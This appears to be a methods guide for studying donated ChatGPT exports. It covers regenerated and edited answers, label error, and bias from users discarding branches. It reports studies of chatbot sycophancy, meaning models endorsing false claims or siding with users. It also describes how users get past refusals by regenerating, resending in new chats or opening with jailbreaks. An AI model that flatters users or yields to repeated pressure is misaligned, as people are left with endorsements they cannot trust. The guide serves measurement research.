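The analyst should also exclude interrupted answers and any that ChatGPT may have written for a side-by-side comparison, since OpenAI could use those comparisons to test a different model. Answers to a prompt that the user re-sent unchanged through the edit feature can stay in.

If the user switched on web search before regenerating, the two answers aren't repeats. But if the settings were the same and ChatGPT searched the web when writing a2 but not a1, the search was part of the variation, and excluding the pair would make the model look less variable than it is. The export may not show which of these happened, so it is best to report the result with and without pairs in which only one answer used search.

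A shared model name is weak evidence that two answers came from the same system. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared ChatGPT-4o in the chat interface with the model of the same name in the API, which programs use to send prompts to a model. The chat version referred users to help 40 times as often. Sibling answers both come from the chat interface, so they won't differ for this reason, but the result shows how much systems with the same model name can differ.

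Even careful experimenters can't rule out every hidden change. For *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent each test question five times through the websites of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They used new accounts on the same subscription, turned off memory, and opened a fresh browser profile for each trial. They still couldn't tell which version of a model had answered, or whether the companies were running experiments on some accounts. Donors' accounts had none of these controls, so a memory saved after a1, for example, could have affected a2.

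Gradual changes to a model are especially easy to mistake for chance. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing the brands that models recommend, treats them as a separate source of variation that researchers must test for. In an export, researchers can compare siblings written a minute apart with siblings written a day apart. If those written a day apart disagree more often, something besides chance probably changed, and the study should keep only siblings written close together.

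Stored answers can make a model look less variable than it is. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) warns that a service may return a saved copy when it receives the same question again, which would look like perfect consistency. Two long siblings with identical text are therefore worth checking by hand.

### How often do siblings disagree?

The simplest measure is the share of sibling pairs that differ on one coded behaviour, such as refusing a request or endorsing a false claim. Suppose a model refuses a certain request with probability p each time, and the answers are independent. The first answer is a refusal and the second isn't with probability p(1 − p). The reverse order has the same probability, so

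P(two siblings differ) = 2p(1 − p)

The probability that a pair differs is 0.48 at p = 0.4 and 0.095 at p = 0.05. Its maximum is 0.5, at p = 0.5. If clearly more than half of the pairs in a large collection differ, they aren't a random sample of independent repeats. The most likely reason is that users regenerate refusals more often than other answers.

A related check uses the order of the answers. Among true repeats, a refusal followed by an answer should be about as common as an answer followed by a refusal. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) lists exchangeability, meaning that the order of repeats doesn't matter, among the assumptions needed to separate sources of variation. Users' choices can violate this assumption even if the model never changed.

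A real collection contains many prompts, each with its own probability p of being refused. If a model refuses every request with probability 0.4, 48% of sibling pairs will differ in whether the model refuses. If a model always refuses two requests in five and never refuses the others, no pairs will differ in this way. Both models refuse 40% of requests overall, so a study with only one answer per prompt can't distinguish them.

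Siblings can also show how much of the variation in a dataset is due to chance. Wang splits the variance of a score into a part from differences between questions and a part from re-answering the same question. For a yes-or-no behaviour with an overall rate r, the total variance is r(1 − r), and the part from re-answering is half the rate at which sibling pairs disagree. If r is 0.4 and 12% of pairs disagree, the total is 0.24 and the part from re-answering is 0.06. A quarter of the variation is then due to chance, and the rest is due to differences between questions.

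A single pair is much more informative when its answers differ. If the conditions hold, one refusal and one compliant answer prove that the model could do both. Two refusals say little about how variable the model is, because a model that refuses half the time will give matching answers in half of all pairs. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, collected 21 answers to each of 240 short moral scenarios, and note that even 21 matching answers are compatible with a probability of up to 13% for the opposite verdict.

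### Errors in the labels

Some of the measured disagreement comes from the labeling. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models, 20 times each, and had Claude 3.5 Haiku label every reply as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance. Some prompts produced five identical replies at the lowest randomness setting, but Haiku labeled them inconsistently for 9 of 154 such prompts with one of the Qwen models and 1 of 643 with Llama.

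If a coder mislabels each answer at random with probability e, two siblings that truly match will get different labels with probability e′ = 2e(1 − e). An error rate of 5% is enough to make 9.5% of matching pairs look different. The analyst can correct for this:

true disagreement = (observed disagreement − e′) / (1 − 2e′)

If e is 5%, the correction reduces an observed disagreement of 20% to 13%. This correction is too large if the coder tends to make the same mistake on both siblings, which is likely when their texts are similar. Labelling a sample of answers twice will measure the coder's consistency, but it won't reveal mistakes the coder makes both times.

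### Why must each fork be analysed as a group?

A prompt with two answers has one sibling pair, but a prompt with 21 answers has 210. If every pair counted equally, one person who regenerated an answer 20 times would outweigh 200 people who did it once. The 210 pairs are also far from independent, since each answer appears in 20 of them.

The fix is to calculate one figure per group of answers to the same prompt. If k of the n answers show the behaviour,

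disagreement in the group = 2k(n − k) / (n(n − 1))

With two refusals among five answers, this is 12/20, or 0.6. The analyst can then average the values across groups. If a few donors account for most of the regenerations, the analyst can average within each donor first and then across donors.

Controlled studies group their data for the same reason. *Semantic Variability of Replies Across LLMs* (2026) compared several generated replies to each message, using a statistical model that gave each message its own baseline. Donated data also needs to be grouped by donor, because one person's prompts tend to resemble each other. The analyst can therefore calculate a confidence interval by repeating the analysis many times, each time drawing whole donors at random with replacement.

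A small collection gives only a rough estimate. If 20 of 100 pairs differ, and each pair comes from a different donor, the 95% confidence interval for the rate of differing pairs is about 12% to 28%.

### What do controlled repeats find?

No published study appears to have measured a model's variability from the siblings in real exports. Moore and colleagues had suitable files from ten of their participants, but they reduced each tree to one path before analyzing it. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023) is a public dataset of conversation trees with several replies to the same prompt, but people wrote most of those replies. The benchmark for export data therefore has to come from researchers who repeated prompts on purpose.

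The closest match to sibling answers in an export comes from *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026). Sycophancy here means sparing users' feelings, or siding with them, when criticism is due. Klem and Peters took 1,000 Reddit posts whose writers had been judged by other users to be in the wrong, and submitted each post three times, in new chats, to the ordinary websites of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. They then used GPT-4o to label every reply for three kinds of sycophancy.

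All three replies got the same label in 75.8% of cases. This figure needs converting before comparison with a rate for pairs. When three yes-or-no labels aren't unanimous, exactly two of the three pairs differ, so the disagreement rate for pairs is two thirds of 24.2%, or about 16%. It ranges from 8% for validating the user to 22% for softening criticism.

Klem and Peters also asked for one-word verdicts on both sides of a conflict, and counted the model as sycophantic if it sided with whoever was telling the story. That label was the same in all three rounds 91.4% of the time, for a disagreement rate of about 6%. The disagreement rate therefore depended heavily on the behaviour being measured and the form of the answer, even with the same four products.

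Larsen's main result is higher, with the label changing at least once on 18% to 28% of prompts, depending on the model, but it is based on 20 answers per prompt, which offer many more chances for a change than two do. A model that refuses with probability 0.05 will give a mix of refusals and other answers in 9.5% of pairs and 64% of sets of 20. Larsen also varied the temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are, so some of the changes were between answers generated at different settings.

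Larsen's figures for a single temperature are a better comparison. At temperature 1.0, the most random setting tested, on average 94.2% of the five answers to a prompt shared the most common label. This implies that 8% to 12% of pairs of answers to the same prompt had different labels.

| Study | Repeats | Behaviour | Pairs that differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klem and Peters | 3 per prompt | Three kinds of sycophancy | 16% |
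| Klem and Peters | 3 per conflict | Siding with both parties | 6% |
| Larsen | 5 per prompt, at temperature 1.0 | Refusal, partial answer or compliance | 8–12% |

Whole conversations can vary more than single answers. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) ran each of 148 conversations twice with identical settings, using a language model as the user, and the verdicts matched 79.1% of the time. This is a reason to compare only the siblings themselves, since later answers on a2's branch depend on the user's reply to a2 as well as on chance.

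These rates depend on the questions asked as well as the model. In Larsen's data, 89% of the copyright-related requests were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 answers had the same label, while none of the 15 self-harm requests were. The review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* describes an experiment in which McBain and colleagues (2025) asked three chatbots 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each. ChatGPT and Claude answered the very-low-risk questions directly every time, so no two repeats would have differed on that measure. Two collections of exports can therefore have different disagreement rates because their donors asked about different things.

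API studies may also make models look slightly more consistent than they are for ordinary users. Wang and colleagues found that two runs of the same question agreed 2.1 percentage points more often through the API than on the chatbot websites.

Scores that combine many answers are steadier than single coded answers because chance variation partly cancels out across a questionnaire's items. In *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), gpt-5.4 filled in the same questionnaires 20 times for each of 28 simulated people. Its reliability was 0.93 on a scale where 1 means perfectly repeatable, compared with 0.78 for real people in published studies.

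Answer length is less stable. *CASTILLO* (2025) collected ten answers per prompt from each model under fixed settings, and the typical spread in length ranged from a few dozen tokens (word fragments) to a couple of hundred. A sibling that is much shorter than the original is therefore weak evidence that the user asked for a shorter answer.

Disagreement between siblings may also show which prompts have answers that a user could get the model to change by objecting. Huang and Zhang had a simulated user contradict each model's verdict. This had an effect about 40 percentage points larger on scenarios where the model's 21 earlier answers had been split than on those where they had all agreed. Nobody has tested this on exports, but it would be easy to check whether users' objections change the answer more often when siblings disagree.

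### What can answers to an edited prompt show?

The answers a3 and a5 follow the same history (u1, a2) but different prompts, u2 and u4. A difference between them could come from the new wording, from chance, or from both. If the model shows a behaviour with probability p after the old wording and q after the new one,

P(the two answers differ) = p(1 − p) + q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first two terms add up to the average disagreement between true siblings for the two wordings. The edit adds only the last term, which is small unless the effect is very large. If an edit raises the probability from 0.4 to 0.6, the disagreement rate rises from 48% to 52%, and few collections are big enough to detect that increase.

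Counting the direction of each change works better. In the same example, the behaviour appears only after the edit in 36% of pairs and only before it in 16%. The difference of 20 points equals q − p. The analyst has to group similar edits first, such as those that add a claim to be a doctor, because different kinds of edit may have opposite effects that cancel out.

One edit pair can't show whether the answers differ because of the wording or by chance. *Brittlebench* (2026), a test of how rewording affects models, ran each version of a question only once, so it treats its estimate of the wording effect as an upper bound. Edits in an export usually have the same limitation, although some edited prompts also have regenerated answers.

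How much this matters depends on the measure. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, with ten versions of the prompt and 100 answers per version. They divided the variance of two scores between the possible sources:

| Source of variance | Originality of the ideas | Number of ideas |
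|---|---|---|
| Choice of model | 41% | 51% |
| Version of the prompt | 36% | 4% |
| Combination of model and prompt | 12% | Not given separately |
| Repeating the same prompt | 11% | 34% |

A difference in originality after an edit could well be due to the wording, but a difference in the number of ideas is more likely to be chance. Some prompt versions changed much more than the phrasing, for instance by giving the model a creative persona, so the 36% is probably too high for small edits.

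Researchers can also create edit pairs under controlled conditions. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) held a conversation fixed up to a chosen message, rewrote that message, and generated new replies to both versions. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) measured the effects of chance and wording separately, using ten runs of one wording and 30 different wordings of each question.

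Researchers could do the same with prompts from an export, if the donors agree to have their text sent to a model again. Generating ten new answers each to u2 and u4, with u1 and a2 as the preceding context, would show whether the edit had a consistent effect. The result would apply to the current model as the researchers access it, which may differ from what the user had.

### What can a retry on another model show?

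If a1 and a2 came from different models, they provide a small comparison of those models in one real context. Both models received the same prompt, so a difference between the answers can't be due to one prompt being harder. Wang calculates how much using the same questions helps on HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions. If two models each answer about half of the questions correctly, their scores must differ by about 11 points to be statistically significant when the analysis ignores which questions each got right. Comparing the models question by question reduces this to 8 points, and also averaging over many answers per question reduces it to between 2 and 4.

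An export rarely contains many answers per model, so one pair can't show which model refuses more often. Many pairs can, if the analyst counts how often the change goes in each direction, as with edits. Even then, the result applies only to prompts where users switched models, and switching may also have changed the tools or OpenAI's hidden instructions.

Order is another problem, because the second model always answers a prompt that the first has already answered. If users mostly switch after a refusal, the second model will look more compliant even if both are equally strict. Researchers should therefore analyse pairs where users switched from model A to model B separately from those where they switched from B to A.

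The history can also favour one model. If the example user had retried a5 on another model, the new model would have received a2, which the first model wrote, as part of its own conversation. It might have continued in the same tone or accepted a claim it wouldn't have made itself. Retries of the first answer in a chat avoid this, because neither model has written anything yet.

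## Why do people abandon a branch, and how does that bias the record?

An export shows that a user replaced an answer or a prompt, but not why. If users mostly replace answers that contradict them, the current paths will make the model look more agreeable than it is, or less agreeable if they mostly replace answers they find too flattering.

| Possible reason | What the export might show | Likely effect on current paths |
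|---|---|---|
| Bad answer | A clearer prompt, or just a new answer | Answers look better than usual |
| Refusal | A refusal beside an answer that complies | Fewer refusals |
| Error | Partial text or an unusual `status` | Fewer failures |
| Curiosity | Several complete answers | Little, unless the user returns to a favourite |
| Typing mistake | A small correction soon after the original | Little |
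| Wish for agreement | An answer that contradicts the user beside one that doesn't | More agreement |

These traces suggest why a user abandoned a branch but don't prove it. Users can leave the same pair of siblings whether they replace a wrong answer or a correct one they didn't like, so an analyst can't distinguish the two cases without knowing whether the original answer was correct.

### Curiosity and unclear prompts

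Fiction is the clearest case of people branching without being dissatisfied. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues, 2026) studied story requests in the public WildChat dataset. It grouped requests with similar wording and linked each one to the most similar earlier request, producing 24,291 trees. Half had three prompts or fewer, and the largest had 1,811. Users changed the plot most often, but they also swapped characters or moved a story to another country, so an earlier version in such a tree isn't necessarily a failure.

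Some users also resend a prompt that the model has already answered. Among sensitive story prompts, 8% of those that followed an ordinary answer were unchanged repeats sent within two hours, compared with 17% of those that followed a refusal. Refusals therefore seem to cause some of the repeats.

People also edit a prompt when ChatGPT has misunderstood it. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) has a category for messages that correct ChatGPT's reading of an earlier prompt, such as "no i mean without using boolean". If a student edits the original prompt instead, no such message appears on the current path.

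Even typed repeats are hard to interpret. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) gives two examples of users who tried again without explaining what was wrong. One repeated a request and added the word "Best". The other had already received 20 more ideas for summer camp themes and asked for another 20, but may just have wanted more ideas.

*When Agentic Retrieval Fails Silently* (2026) describes a similar problem in a creative assistant, where 44.4% of chat users reformulated a request, compared with 33.1% of people who searched a gallery. Gallery users reformulated when the results were irrelevant, but chat users mostly wanted to change something the assistant had made ("make it bluer"). The coding scheme in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) avoids part of the problem by labeling requests to regenerate an answer separately from explicit criticism. Researchers who label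 branches should also separate the two.

### Retries as a training signal

Work on companion chatbots has treated a retry as a sign of dissatisfaction. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) worked with Chai, an app whose chatbots play friends, mentors and fictional characters. Their paper, *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, defines the retry rate as the share of responses that users regenerated at least once. In the example tree, this rate is 1 in 5 across all answers but 0 in 2 on the current path, because the retried answer, a1, isn't on that path.

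Irvine and colleagues assumed that a response was unsatisfactory if the user regenerated it and reasonable otherwise. They used these labels to train a reward model, a second model that scores possible responses. The chatbot then generated several responses to each message, and the app showed the one with the highest score.

In a 30-day trial with new users, a reward model trained on retries increased retention by 24.7% relative to a chatbot without a reward model. Training on whether the user kept talking increased it by 12.1%, and combining both signals increased it by 30.3%. So retries contained information about which responses kept people coming back. But this doesn't prove that every retried response was bad, because retries can still be a useful signal when users retry many good responses, as long as they retry bad ones more often.

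The trial also measured engagement, not accuracy. If users had retried responses that contradicted them, the reward model could have learned to prefer agreement. A related study, *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023), found that training a chatbot to get replies had a similar side effect. The chatbot became more controversial, possibly because people reply to provocation.

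### What feedback in later messages can tell us

Recent studies of user feedback mostly examine the messages people type after an answer, not the branches they abandon. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations from two public collections, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. More than half of those messages contained feedback, and very little of it was praise.

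Praise was also a poor guide to quality. Some users praised the model because it had complied with an inappropriate request, and others used praise to encourage it to do something harmful. Refusals explained little of the criticism, since they made up less than 3% of responses and were about as common before criticism as before praise. Refusals could still be a reason for branching, because a user who regenerates a refusal may never type a complaint.

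Liu and colleagues used the content of criticism to train a better model, and saw gains on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones. In a reply, *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue that the feedback is useful and that automatic judges miss the improvement. They asked two models to revise answers from real conversations, with and without the user's feedback. The feedback raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for the larger model and from 26% to 53% for the smaller one.

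In cases where only the revision with feedback had fixed the problem, a strong language model preferred that revision just 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller. These figures are approximate because people who checked which real problems had been fixed agreed only weakly with the automatic labels.

Even useful feedback may apply to only one person. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later says that it should be vegan. The first recipe could still suit other people who ask. A model classified only 47.9% of the feedback as something that should apply to all users with the same question.

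*Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a related "Signal-or-Noise Dilemma". Feedback that differs greatly from what a model would predict may contain new information or may simply be wrong, and the model can't reliably distinguish the two.

A regeneration is even harder to interpret than a typed complaint because the click doesn't record what, if anything, was wrong with the answer. One student in *From Retrieval to Synthesis*, by contrast, identified the exact error by telling ChatGPT "you forgot to include the density". Findings about typed feedback therefore show how difficult the problem is, but they don't show how often users were dissatisfied with the answers they regenerated.

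### Can a rating be tied to one answer?

A thumbs-down on an answer just before the user regenerated it would be good evidence of dissatisfaction. As documented, each rating in `message_feedback.json` identifies the conversation but may not identify the answer. *Data Models* also lists an `id` but doesn't explain it.

The `id` looks more like an identifier for the rating than for the message, because the example in *ChatGPT Export Format* uses the placeholder `fb-uuid`. Portable AI Memory mentions text descriptions with the ratings. If an export contains them, they might quote the answer or describe what was wrong with it.

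An analyst can search the mapping for each rating's `id`, checking both node and message identifiers. If there is no match, the time of the rating can still narrow down which answer was rated. The two files use different time formats, so the analyst has to convert the times to the same format and time zone before comparing them. In the example, a1 arrived at 0:10 and a2 at 0:50, so a thumbs-down at 0:40 must belong to a1, but one at 5:30 could belong to any of the first four answers.

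### Regenerating until the model agrees

Suppose a user asks whether her plan is good and regenerates the answer until ChatGPT agrees, stopping after three answers at most. Each answer agrees with probability 0.4, whatever the earlier answers said. The last answer disagrees only if all three do, so it agrees with probability

1 − 0.6³ = 78.4%

With 1,000 such users, the expected numbers are:

| Answer | Users who receive it | Agrees | Disagrees |
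|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,000 | 400 | 600 |
| Second | 600 | 240 | 360 |
| Third | 360 | 144 | 216 |
| Total | 1,960 | 784 | 1,176 |

A researcher who looks only at current paths finds 784 agreeing answers out of 1,000, or 78.4%. Pooling all the answers, including those on abandoned branches, gives 784 out of 1,960, or 40%, which is the model's true rate.

Pooling works here because the user decides whether there will be another answer but doesn't influence its content. The agreement rate is 40% in every row of the table. The current paths contain all 784 agreeing answers but only 216 of the 1,176 that disagree, so their 78.4% agreement rate reflects both the model's tendency to agree and the user's decision about when to stop.

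Two other ways of using the branches go wrong:

- **Averaging within each prompt first** gives 56.8%. This method normally stops heavy regenerators from dominating a result, but here a user who gets agreement immediately counts as 100% on the basis of one answer.
- **Using only prompts with siblings** gives 24.6%, because the first answer to every one of those prompts disagreed. It also inflates the disagreement between siblings, from a true 48% to 56% if each prompt counts equally.

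The direction of the bias depends on what the user wants. If she wants a tough critic and regenerates until ChatGPT disagrees, the last answer agrees in only 0.4³ = 6.4% of cases. If she always asks for two answers out of curiosity and leaves the second one open, the current path shows the correct agreement rate of 40%.

Real users are unlikely to be this consistent. Suppose instead that users replace 15% of first answers that disagree and 5% of those that agree, and never regenerate more than once. The rate on current paths would then be 42.4%, not 78.4%. The 15% and 5% figures are invented, but researchers can calculate the real ones from exports by labelling the first answers and counting how many of each kind users replaced.

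A difference between those percentages would show that current paths are biased, even if no user was looking for agreement, because the disagreeing answers may just have been badly written. Finding out whether users rejected good answers because they were unwelcome would require judging the quality of the answers separately.

### Where pooling fails

Pooling gives the model's average rate only if agreement is equally likely for every prompt. Suppose half of the users ask ChatGPT to endorse a false medical claim, which it does 10% of the time, and the other half ask it to praise a poem, which it does 70% of the time. They all follow the same rule of stopping at agreement or after three answers. For 1,000 users of each kind:

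| Prompt | First answers that agree | All answers that agree | Last answers that agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical claim | 100 of 1,000 | 271 of 2,710 | 271 of 1,000 |
| Poem | 700 of 1,000 | 973 of 1,390 | 973 of 1,000 |
| Both | 40% | 30.3% | 62.2% |

The average prompt has a 40% chance of agreement, but the pooled rate is 30.3% because users with a medical claim have to try more often and so contribute almost twice as many answers. Pooling removes the effect of choosing a final answer but gives extra weight to contexts where the model rarely agrees.

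Counting only first answers gives the right result in both examples because each prompt contributes one answer, generated before the user could reject anything. This reduces the sample, here from 4,100 answers to 2,000. A study can also report the pooled rate, and a large gap between the two rates suggests that users regenerate more in some contexts than in others.

Later in a conversation, even first answers depend on which earlier answers the user kept. If the example user continued from a2 because it agreed with her, the model had that agreement in its context when it wrote a3. The sample least affected by this selection is the first answer to the original version of each opening prompt.

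When a user edits a prompt, the original version is especially important because the model may be more likely to agree with one wording than another. If a user changes "Is this a good plan?" to "Explain why this is a good plan", pooling the answers doesn't estimate how the model responds to either prompt.

### Measuring sycophancy

In a study of sycophancy, first answers are the better measure of how readily a model agrees, while current paths are better for studying what users were left with, such as whether someone ended a chat with the model's endorsement of a dangerous plan.

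But neither captures the user's experience. A user who received two objections before an endorsement had a chance to read the objections, unlike one who received the endorsement straight away. A study of harm should therefore keep all the answers in order, including the discarded ones, and treat the two cases as different experiences.

The current path can also hide how a user pressured the model. A student in *From Retrieval to Synthesis* typed "i said its A, so say that", so anyone reading the conversation can see that the student demanded agreement. If the student had instead regenerated the answer until it was A, the current path would contain only a question and the answer A, and the model would appear to have chosen it freely.

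### Measuring refusals

Some users leave after a refusal and others try again. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, compared conversations that began with nearly identical risky prompts to the same model, which refused some and answered others. If chance determined which prompts were refused, any difference in what users did next was probably an effect of the refusal.

Kireyev had enough data for 13 combinations of a model and a dataset. In seven of them, a refusal made users less likely to send another message, by about 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. Kireyev estimated that refusals by GPT-3.5 Turbo made another message more likely, but this estimate was very uncertain. Kireyev attributes it to persistent users who retried the request.

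If a user leaves after a refusal, the refusal remains the last response on the current path. If she regenerates it and gets an answer, the refusal ends up on a discarded branch. Current paths therefore keep the refusals that ended conversations but omit many that users got past.

Users who leave can also make a model seem to refuse less as conversations get longer. If people with risky requests give up after an early refusal, the later messages come mostly from people with ordinary requests. The refusal rate falls even if the model treats every request the same way throughout.

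In the study of story prompts, about 17% of the prompts that followed a refusal were unchanged repeats, and these got past the refusal about 36% of the time for the average user. Multiplying the two rates suggests that roughly 6 in every 100 refusals with a follow-up prompt would be missing from current paths if users had regenerated the response instead of resending the prompt. The real number could be higher because this estimate leaves out reworded prompts.

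Many retries don't create a branch. Deshmukh and colleagues linked some story prompts to earlier versions, and for 94.2% of those prompts, the earlier version was in a different conversation. ChatGPT users may retry in a new chat less often, since they can edit a prompt in place, but researchers who include every branch will still miss attempts in separate chats unless they compare prompts across the donor's whole history. Each of those chats has its own current path, so a refusal in one stays in the count, and one request retried across several chats looks like several unrelated requests.

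Starting a new conversation seemed to help. Among users who tried both, repeated prompts got past the refusal 28% of the time in a new conversation, compared with 7% in the same conversation. One possible reason is that the model no longer received its own refusal as context. Regenerating in ChatGPT also leaves the refusal off the new answer's path, so it might work about as well as a new chat, but the WildChat results don't test this.

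First answers are an imperfect measure of how often a model refuses, because some users try to prevent refusals from the start. In 83.1% of the trees that contained a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's restrictions), the first jailbreak was at the root. A low refusal rate on opening prompts may therefore partly reflect how carefully users worded them.

### Consent and redaction for discarded text

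Researchers need the discarded branches to correct these biases, so they have to ask donors for text that the donors may think is gone. Suppose u2 contains a friend's full name and diagnosis, and the user rewrites it as u4, leaving out both. Those details are no longer on the current path, but u2 is still in the file, and a3 may repeat them. If the user donates the file, researchers receive the details without the friend's consent.

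A donor can't be expected to know that. OpenAI's list of what an Edu export can include covers conversations, files and metadata, but doesn't mention earlier versions of prompts. A consent form should explain it directly, for example:

> Your file may contain earlier versions of prompts you rewrote and answers you replaced, even if ChatGPT no longer shows them. If you agree, we will collect these too.

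A tool that takes only the conversation JSON, like Epoch AI's, can still collect every branch, so collecting fewer files doesn't solve the problem. Redacting account details isn't enough either. By default, the converter documented in *Data Models* hides the email address, phone number and birth year in the account profile, but any prompt could contain the same details.

In *From Retrieval to Synthesis*, the team anonymized the histories before any researcher read them. For exports with branches, that step should work as follows:

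1. Process every node in the mapping, including hidden nodes, reasoning and tool results. A tool result can contain the full text of a web page or an extract from an uploaded file.
2. Check conversation titles, attachment names and any comments in the feedback file.
3. When the software finds a name on one branch, search for it on the other branches and in the donor's other conversations.
4. Replace each name with its own code and use that code everywhere. If "Anna" in u2 and "Ben" in u4 both became "[name]", two different prompts could end up with identical text, and the edit would look like a resend.

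Researchers also need to be careful when quoting discarded branches. Deshmukh and colleagues paraphrased their examples to protect users' privacy, even though WildChat's users had agreed to publication. Paraphrasing is even more justified for a prompt that its author chose to replace.

Donors should be able to see their discarded branches before deciding whether to share them. If donors leave these branches out, researchers have only the current paths and can't tell how often users rejected other answers first. As a compromise, software on the donor's own device could label each answer as agreement, disagreement or refusal, then delete the discarded text. Researchers could still calculate how often first answers fell into each category, but they couldn't check the labels on text they never received.
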